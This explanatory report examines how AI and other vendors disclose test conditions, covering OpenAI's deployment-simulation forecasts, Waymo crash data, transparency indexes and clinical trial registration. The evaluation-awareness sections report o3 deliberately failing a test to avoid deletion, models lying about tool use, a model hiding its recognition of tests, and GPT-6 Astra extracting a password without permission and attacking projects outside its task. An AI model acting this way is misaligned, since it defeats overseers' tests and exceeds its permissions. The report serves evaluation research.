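Injuries are much easier to study. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That works out to roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study covering about 50 million miles found 68% fewer crashes. Waymo's figure counts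 only crashes that injured someone, so the difference between the two doesn't show that Waymo overstated its results.

Even 271 million miles can be too few to test a single condition. If 1% of them were in fog, Waymo would have driven 2.7 million miles in fog. Even if its cars had injured nobody in those miles, Waymo would need 3.9 million to show that they injure people in fog no more often than human drivers do on average. Waymo could still publish the number of miles and crashes in fog and let readers judge the uncertainty.

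### Which omissions each explanation covers

Commercial interest better explains why vendors don't publish what they know, while the difficulty of testing better explains why they don't run certain tests. Several common omissions fit neither explanation well.

| What is missing | Does difficulty explain it? | Does interest explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of variants tried | No, the vendor has the number | Yes, leaving it out makes the score look better |
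| Hospitals and scanners used to test a medical device | No, the vendor knows them | Possibly, if the list would look short |
| Separate scores for groups of patients | Partly, because small groups give noisy scores | Partly, but published research often omits them too |
| Conversations of several messages | No, outsiders have simulated them cheaply | Possibly, because scores usually fall |
| What users do with the answers | Mostly, because it takes a trial with people | Little direct evidence |
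| Deaths and other very rare failures | Yes | Not needed |
| Faults in a vendor's servers | Mostly | No, undetected faults drive customers away |

For medical devices, the simplest explanation may be that the FDA doesn't require the information, and vendors have little reason to volunteer details that their competitors leave out. A single-site study doesn't prove a commercial motive. Most of the research models in the reviews of medical imaging also did worse at new hospitals, and many of their developers had nothing to sell.

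OpenAI's conduct fits commercial interest better than difficulty of testing. The company explained in detail which settings had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, but gave no absolute rates when it reported safer answers in long conversations about suicide. Either disclosure would have been easy, and OpenAI made only the one that improved its image. However, two examples from one company can't establish a pattern.

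### A study that could separate them

Researchers could separate the effects of commercial interest and difficulty of testing by comparing vendors that face the same difficulty. They might choose 40 products for reading chest X-rays and ten conditions, such as portable machines, particular makes of scanner and patients with metal implants. They would save a copy of each vendor's public documents, then test all 40 on the same images in every condition.

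Testing on a Canon scanner costs every vendor roughly the same. If the difficulty of testing explains the omissions, vendors whose products do badly on Canon scanners should leave out that test about as often as vendors whose products do well. If 80% of the first group left it out and only 20% of the second, commercial interest would be the better explanation. Comparing products within one condition also avoids the problem with fog, which is both expensive to test and hard for every product, so either explanation could account for its omission.

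The researchers could then offer free, labelled test images to a randomly chosen half of the vendors. If cost was the obstacle, these vendors should start publishing results, including poor ones. If they published only good results or declined the images, cost would be a weak explanation for the missing results.

This would still not show whether a silent vendor was hiding a bad result or had avoided running the test. That would require access to unpublished tests, many of which the FDA already holds. The FDA could check whether the results vendors left out of their summaries were worse than those they included, and publish the comparison without naming any product.

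## Whether evidence from real use can take the place of disclosure

Buyers who can't rely on a vendor's tests could look at how its system performs in real use, as people who hold the third view recommend. But those results arrive after customers have begun to depend on the system. OpenAI has tried to address this delay with Deployment Simulation, which uses conversations with an old model to forecast how a new one will behave.

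### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything that came before each message and delete everything after it, including the old reply.
2. Have the candidate model write a new reply.
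3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another language model grade each reply for known misbehaviours, and use the share of bad replies as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Safety tests usually consist of prompts chosen for their difficulty, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. A random sample of real messages doesn't have this problem. No user sees the candidate model's replies to these messages, so a bad one does no harm. The method's last step can also show that the developer was wrong.

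The method replaces only one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded to the new reply or how the conversation would have continued. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. This is a little surprising because models perform badly when facts arrive over several messages, but many of the sampled conversations were presumably already several messages long.

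### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tool use.

In 13 cases across three releases, the real rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual set of hard prompts did so in seven, about as many as expected by chance. However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

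Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a misbehaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 7.

Williams and colleagues preregistered a prediction that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation would beat the assumption that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. The prediction failed: the simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The simulation did better than the hard prompts in six of the nine categories where they could compare the two (p = 0.047). They don't count this as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

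The forecasts they scored were also made after OpenAI had released GPT-5.4. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and filed new ones on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. That is a fair way to test a method, but a release decision can only use the forecasts available at the time. With the March forecasts, neither comparison was statistically significant.

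The table shows five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

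The method did best in the top row, where it predicted that lying about tools would triple. In the bottom three rows, it predicted a fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate rose. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change would have been about three times too low.

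Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the third step. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have exposed it before that release. However, they ran the search in hindsight, and the result covers only one fairly common behaviour.

### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again after release, this time with conversations from the new model. Let $r(X)$ be the real rate for the new model $X$, and let $r(X \to Y)$ be the simulated rate when $X$ continues conversations that users had with model $Y$. The error in the forecast is then a product of two ratios:

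$$\frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X)} = \frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X \to X)} \times \frac{r(X \to X)}{r(X)}$$

The ratio $r(X \to Y)/r(X \to X)$ measures the effect of using conversations from the old model, because everything else stays the same. The ratio $r(X \to X)/r(X)$ measures the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. If one ratio is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel.

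Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. If it had matched the real one perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the test software and the software ChatGPT's users get, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can improve its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask next year. It also means a sample of real conversations isn't enough to make a test realistic, because the software around the model can affect the results. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, one model got very different scores with two harnesses.

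By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting such forecasts routinely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the median error from the environment at a factor of 1.2. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicts about 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns, a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in bad responses on mental health. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its published forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. It promised to make such checks a priority. Until a company checks its forecasts, readers have little more reason to trust them than any other result it reports about itself.

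Even a rate that a company measures after release can soon be out of date. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of that variation probably came from OpenAI changing the system prompt and making other adjustments after release.

### The uses that the sample left out

The sample came only from people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It also excluded:

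- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to large organisations
- the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- Temporary Chats
- conversations by OpenAI's own staff
- any conversation with an attached file.

A law firm that uploads contracts to ChatGPT Enterprise is therefore outside the sample for two reasons. The forecasts might still hold for the firm, but the firm can't learn that from the study. The omission of Temporary Chats is also worrying because people may use them for subjects they most want to keep private, such as their health.

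Evidence from real use also misses rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and describes it as a complement to adversarial tests. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing a case.

Agentic tasks are harder to replay than chats because the agent edits files, sends requests and depends on systems that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the results of the agent's actions. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and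 tried to pick the real one. It picked the basic simulation instead 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only versions of online services.

A convincing simulation can still omit a lot. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar method for testing customer-service agents. The method can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and it caught failed tool use and a server that lacked a component for reading the model's tool requests. But it replaces any tool that would change something with an imitation, so it doesn't test delays, lasting changes to a customer's records or the behaviour of the systems behind the tools. A test like this would probably have missed Anthropic's 2026 bug, which appeared only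 when a user came back after an hour.

### Whether the model can tell

Evaluation awareness is one of the main reasons for preferring real conversations to invented ones, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing set.

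Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had separate copies of the model judge whether a transcript came from a test, searched its reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and searched for any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

| Share of transcripts | Real use | Simulation | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
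| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The clues in the standard tests were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations the model mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or wanting help with homework.

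Of the three measures, those based on a model's reasoning are easier to fool, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to O'Brien, when the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who looked only at the disclosures would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

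The results for a later model are less reassuring than those for GPT-5.2. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as extracting a password without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

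Part of the difference may come from Astra rather than the simulation, since the original traffic came from several models and Astra may be more suspicious than they were. OpenAI gives more weight to the comparison of real and simulated continuations, in which the judge took the simulated one for real 42.6% of the time. When the company dropped every task in which either model had expressed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This doesn't settle the matter, because models don't always write down their suspicions. The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, and that Astra has more control over what it writes in that reasoning.

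Awareness of being tested was a bigger problem in tests with invented scenarios. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed such awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo's scenarios and methods differed from OpenAI's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that replaying real tasks helps.

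Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside its assignment. It often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know whether Astra would have held back if it had thought the projects were real.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

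Independent researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether a public collection, WildChat, could take their place. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

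The forecasts were better than one might expect from chats that were two or three years old. In 95% of cases, they were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is still wide, since a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. But the real rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000, so the forecasts could still separate common problems from very rare ones. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. In about 64% of cases, the WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less.

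Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times as large in six categories closely connected to agentic tasks, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, as in the rest. They also give an average error of only 3.6 times for all the misalignment categories, most of which are the same six, so they must have calculated the two averages differently. The figure of 37 is therefore a poor guide to the size of a typical error, but it does show which forecasts to distrust. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of nothing but a greeting. The sample contains little that resembles an agent working through a long task with tools.

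Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for one category, presenting uncertain information as certain, presumably because the final answer doesn't show the doubts in the reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. For the 11 models that also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI model may grade other OpenAI models leniently, though an older OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking.

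An independent group could therefore use WildChat to compare chatbots for ordinary conversation, but it couldn't do the fifth step of Deployment Simulation, checking the forecast against real use. Sheahan and Carroll could do this because they work at OpenAI and had its real rates. For a model from Google or Anthropic, only the company that runs it could say whether the WildChat forecast was off by a factor of 2 or 20. This kind of outside evidence depends on vendors disclosing something, even if only a table of rates.

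### Hospitals that test a model on their own patients

A hospital is in a better position than an independent researcher because it has its own patients' records. It can run a model in the background for a few months, without showing staff the results, and then compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. It doesn't have to simulate the patients, equipment or record-keeping. Wong and colleagues recommended this kind of local validation for Epic's second sepsis model.

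The main obstacle is the number of cases needed. Suppose a hospital has 40 patients with sepsis a month and a model that catches 60% of them. To measure that rate to within five percentage points, the hospital needs about 370 cases, which would take about nine months to collect.

A hospital also has to repeat its validation, because patients, equipment and software change. If an update lowered the share of cases caught from 60% to 50%, the hospital would need nearly 390 cases from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. It would miss four more cases a month for almost ten months before it had enough data. If the vendor released an update every six months, each new version would arrive before the hospital had finished testing the last.

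Ten such hospitals could collect the same number of cases in a month by pooling their results. They would have to know that they were all running the same version with the same settings, and the vendor would have to tell them when it changed something. A list of the conditions in the vendor's tests would also help them decide where to look. If the vendor had tested the system only on adults, for example, a hospital could begin with its younger patients.

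Running a model in the background can't show what staff do with its alerts, and once staff can see the alerts, the predictions become harder to judge. If a nurse responds to an alert early enough to prevent sepsis, the patient's record contains no sepsis, and the successful alert looks like a false alarm. A hospital could compare wards where staff see the alerts with wards where they don't, but such a trial takes much more work than checking old records.

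### Waymo's crashes and the choice of human drivers

Waymo has far more evidence from use than any hospital, and the main difficulty is deciding what to compare that evidence with. The company reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes across 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. Its figures imply about 379 such crashes per 100 million miles for the human drivers and 68 for its own cars.

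Waymo is right to compare its cars with people driving in the same places. Its advantage would shrink from 82% to about 11% if it used Kalra and Paddock's national figure for human drivers, which was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. That figure is the wrong one to use because it includes long, uneventful drives on motorways and in the countryside, while Waymo mostly drives in cities, where cars meet more traffic and pedestrians. It also counts injured people instead of crashes and leaves out unreported injuries. But because so much of the result depends on how Waymo matches the roads and adjusts for unreported crashes, a reader needs to know exactly how it did both.

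The independent study found 68% fewer crashes, so Waymo's choice of comparison is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. Two objections remain even if the roads match perfectly. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or exhausted and cars too old to have automatic braking, so a car can be safer than that average without being safer than a sober person in a new car. Crash rates also leave out dangerous or disruptive driving that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin and blocked streets during the power cut in San Francisco, and neither would affect the figures unless it led to a crash.

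Like California's disengagement reports, an overall crash rate doesn't break down the miles by weather or type of road. A city with heavy snow can't learn much from even a large number of miles driven in Phoenix.

### Which users the evidence covers, and who goes first

Evidence from real use can replace part of what a vendor would otherwise have to disclose. A hospital that has tested a model on a year of its own patients has little need to know how the model performed at the vendor's three sites. Someone who uses ChatGPT for ordinary questions is probably better served by a forecast based on a million real conversations than by a list of benchmarks.

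Both results still need a description of what they cover. The forecast of 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns applies to GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT conversations without images, among people who share their data. A company that builds a product on the API can tell that the figure may not apply to its product only because OpenAI said where the conversations came from. Otherwise, it might reasonably take the figure as a fact about the model. Similarly, OpenAI warns that its results on internal coding tasks are not a direct measure of safety for outside customers, who use the model differently.

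Evidence from use also requires people to use a system first, and they bear the risk. Deployment Simulation reduces the risk for users of a new model by replaying conversations with the old one, but a company's first product or a major new feature has no earlier conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

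When a forecast is too low, users encounter more cases than predicted. At ten million messages a day, the forecast rate of calculator hacking would have meant 170 cases a day, while the actual rate would have meant 3,520. Most of those cases are trivial, but an equally large error in the forecast for self-harm would not be trivial. Early users may not know that they are supplying the evidence, and some of the people at risk, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving car, never chose to use the product.

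Evidence from real use comes from the first users and benefits later buyers. The first hospital to install a new sepsis model can test it in the background before relying on it, but a patient who opens a new medical chatbot can't. The only evidence then available about how the chatbot handles a vague description or a long conversation comes from tests before release, most of which the vendor has run.

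## What vendors state voluntarily and what compulsory disclosure has changed

How much a system's first users can learn from a vendor's own tests depends on what the vendor publishes about those tests. Companies that make language models publish many scores but few of the settings used to produce them. Compulsory disclosure has a longer history in clinical trials and restaurants, where researchers have tried to measure whether it changed people's behavior.

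### Scores without settings

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, counted how often published scores come with the details needed to repeat the test. By June 2026 they had collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, covering 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. For each combination they looked for two basic settings, the temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are) and the maximum answer length. For agentic tasks they also looked for the plan and limits of the evaluation. At least one of these details was missing in 96.5% of the combinations.

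Vendors appear to report fewer basic details than outsiders do. The collection held results from both the vendor and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, 0.0% of the basic fields were filled in the vendors' records, compared with 16.6% in the outsiders' records.

These figures describe records in a community database, so a blank doesn't prove that the vendor failed to disclose the setting. Contributors submit results directly, copy them from leaderboards or convert the output of testing software. Such software can save settings along with scores, which probably explains some of the outsiders' lead. Someone who copies a score from a company's announcement may leave the temperature blank even if the company gave it in a footnote. The average of zero across 180 pairs seems to reflect how contributors enter data more than what vendors reported.

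The same weakness affects another headline figure, that the median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation (three of 28 fields). Software compiles the database's descriptions of benchmarks from papers and public web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks matched one. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a description and 11% for the others. The median is therefore low mostly because two-thirds of the benchmarks had no description.

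Missing settings still matter to anyone comparing scores. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Of the 181 groups of scores that Reuel and colleagues could compare across organisations, 94 differed by more than their 5% threshold. Some of these groups may mix scores from different tests, because the software that matches benchmark names was right only 77% of the time in a check. For 98% of model and benchmark pairs, only one organisation reported a score, so there was nothing to compare.

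Even a complete record in this database would leave out much about the test conditions. It would include the temperature and the length limit, but not who wrote the prompts or how many messages each conversation contained.

### What companies put in their own reports

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read companies' documents directly for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and let the companies correct mistakes, so the results depend less on data entry. They scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. On the indicators about testing, developers disclosed less as the questions got more specific.

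| What the developer discloses | Developers, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies scored an average of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The drop is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and some had become stricter. Individual cases are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies have also become less willing to take part. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted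 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

When Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 19 indicators, and the scores rose by about ten points. IBM scored 95 points, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. One company declined to take part because it thought such transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to other firms, but the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other firms. Perhaps their customers ask harder questions than people who sign up for a chatbot, though three companies are too few to establish that.

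The index has no indicator for most operating conditions. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, came closer by designing a one-page form and trying to fill it in for three models using the developers' reports. For one of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models, they could list 63 languages used in testing, but they found no stated metric for six of the 11 capability benchmarks and no safety results. The form includes the model's score of 84.8 on MATH-500 but not how the developer calculated that score from the model's answers.

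Voluntary reports also lack a common format. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 of these names and evaluation information under 52. A buyer comparing products would have to search through each document to find the same information.

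Judgements of companies' openness conflict because there is no agreed list of what to disclose. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to score companies' public documents and put xAI among the best, at about 80%, while the Stanford index ranked it last. The two teams looked at different versions of xAI's model, and Mamirov and colleagues gave more weight to safety topics than to training data, so either ranking could be fair.

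### Trial registration

Clinical researchers face a temptation much like that of a vendor with 27 variants of a model. A trial usually measures many things, and some will look good by luck. By the usual standard of significance, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one outcome. If a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that the drug appears to help on at least one is

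$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 40\%$$

Registration is meant to remove this opportunity. Before they know the results, researchers enter the trial in a public register and name its primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment.

The best-known evidence that compulsory disclosure changed anything is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). It examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Each cost more than $500,000 a year, and trials of that size rarely go unpublished. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been on the US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, before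 publication.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the decline in positive results. The share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% before and 64% after), so a shift toward comparing new drugs with effective treatments is unlikely to explain it. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely.

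The older trials on their list more often had easier targets, but that can't explain most of the decline in the success rate. About 16 of the 30 older trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the later ones, and it is usually easier to lower someone's blood pressure than to prevent a death. But among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the success rate still fell from about seven in 14 to one in 21.

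The most direct sign that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary one. If their researchers had been free to pick the primary outcome after seeing the results, about half the trials could have reported success, close to the old rate.

However, registration and the later period coincide exactly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, leaving less for a new drug to add, and approvals of new heart drugs had been declining since about 1998. The dates also weaken the argument for registration, because ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Two published their results in 2000, so they can have been on the register for a few months at most.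 For the trials funded before the register opened, registration could have discouraged a late change of outcome measure but could not have shaped the original plan.

A success rate of 8% is also less strange than it sounds. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials across medicine (28%) significantly favoured the treatment. That is closer to the new rate of 8% than to the old rate of 57%.

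*The relationship between study findings and publication outcome in anesthesia research* provides similar evidence from another field. It followed trials presented at an American conference in 2001–2004, before registration became compulsory, and in 2010–2016, afterward. Trials with positive results were more likely to reach a journal in both periods, but their advantage was much smaller in the second. Like the earlier comparison, this one cannot rule out other causes, though it would be a coincidence if unrelated causes had produced the expected change both times.

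Registration is more like a test plan than a statement of test conditions. To do the equivalent, an AI vendor would name the hospitals, scanners and scoring method, and the number of variants it meant to try, before running the test. A statement written afterward can list every condition tested, but readers have to trust that the vendor hasn't left out conditions where the system did badly.

### Late entries and missing results

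Since 2005, the main medical journals have required researchers to register a trial in advance if they want to publish it. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) noted that many trials were still unregistered or registered late. Of the 101 trials in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, 49 were registered late. Late registration can defeat the purpose of the requirement, because a researcher who registers after the trial has begun may already know which outcome looks promising.

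In the same sample, the primary outcome in the published article differed from the registered one in 23 trials, and none of the articles mentioned the change. The effect of the switch was clear in 16 of these trials, and in six of them it favoured a significant result. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* found a similar pattern among 216 cancer trials, with 36% registered late and 18% switching outcomes. Those figures exclude 74 trials that weren't registered.

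These studies show registration failing, but they also show that it lets anyone catch the switch by comparing the register with the article. That comparison wasn't possible for most of the pre-2000 trials that Kaplan and Irvin examined, and it isn't possible now when a vendor changes its benchmark halfway through testing.

Publishing the results is a separate duty. A US law of 2007 requires it for many trials within a year of completion, but officials could not fine offenders until they adopted a further rule in 2016, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* cites a count by DeVito and others from September 2019, when only 1,722 of the 4,209 trials due to report (41%) had done so by the deadline. It adds that trials funded by companies complied more often than those funded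 by the US government. Commercial interest is evidently not the only reason people fail to disclose.

Trials outside the law report results much less often. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found in October 2020 that about 90% of the universities' trials had no results on the register more than a year after completion. By its count, the US law covered only four of the 1,468 trials with missing results. The comparison is rough, because British universities differ from American sponsors in many ways and may publish their results in journals instead. But 41% of trials covered by the weakly enforced law reported on time, while only about 10% of the British trials had reported at all, which suggests that the legal duty had some effect.

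A rule requiring AI vendors to publish their scores in each condition would resemble this one but be harder to enforce. Officials can use a register of trials to see which results are due. Without a similar list of the tests a vendor has begun, they would not know which scores to ask for.

### Grades in restaurant windows

Supporters of compulsory disclosure often point to the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998. An inspector scores each restaurant out of 100, and the restaurant displays a card in its window with an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change.

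Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not account for the whole fall in admissions, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

The health result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more years of hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before grading began. Illness fell as the outbreak ended, including in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The original analysis had attributed this decline to the grade cards.

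This leaves little evidence that the cards prevented illness, though it doesn't undo the finding that customers noticed the grades. The rise in scores is also hard to interpret, because it could come from lenient inspectors as well as cleaner kitchens. Once grades are posted, the difference between 89 and 90 is worth money to the owner, who may plead for the extra point. In an earlier study of several American cities and counties, Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so customers there learn almost nothing from the card.

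Restaurant grades are an imperfect model for a statement of test conditions, because an outsider inspects the restaurant where the customer will eat, whereas a vendor describes its own test of a product that the customer will use somewhere else. A closer equivalent to restaurant grades would be an official who tests a sepsis model at each hospital and posts the score at the nurses' station. The grades do show that busy people can use a disclosure if it is short and reaches them as they make a decision.

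### Predictive tools in health records

The US regulation HTI-1, which federal health officials issued in December 2023, is the closest of these cases to a statement of test conditions. It requires companies that sell certified software for electronic health records to give customers 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply as part of the software. These include who tested the tool on outside data, how, and in what setting. The requirement took effect in January 2025. A hospital using Epic's sepsis model should therefore be able to look up facts that hospitals once had to get from the sales representative, if at all.

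Outsiders can't easily learn how well vendors comply. The FDA publishes its device summaries, so four separate teams were able to audit them. The HTI-1 information appears inside software that hospitals license, so an auditor would need several hospitals to share what they see. The auditor would also have to read the answers and not just count the filled boxes, because a vendor may mark certain items as unavailable, including the results of external validation, and a form full of such entries can comply with the rule.

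That option is useful because a hospital that sees "not available" beside external validation at least knows not to assume that somebody has done it. But the phrase doesn't distinguish a vendor that never ran the test from one that can't or won't share the result. In the earlier example with three scores, that distinction allowed buyers to draw conclusions from silence.

In December 2025, the same officials proposed removing this requirement as part of a wider cut to the rules for health software. A hospital that wants this information should check whether the proposal has become final, and could write the same 31 items into its contract either way.

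### Format, units, readers and checks

The rules that changed conduct, or at least exposed misconduct, differ from those that mostly produced paper in four ways.

A fixed format makes disclosures easier to check. ClinicalTrials.gov has a field for the primary outcome, so anyone can compare it with the published article in a few minutes. If the FDA's device summaries had a field for the number of hospitals in the evaluation, readers could at least see when it was left blank.

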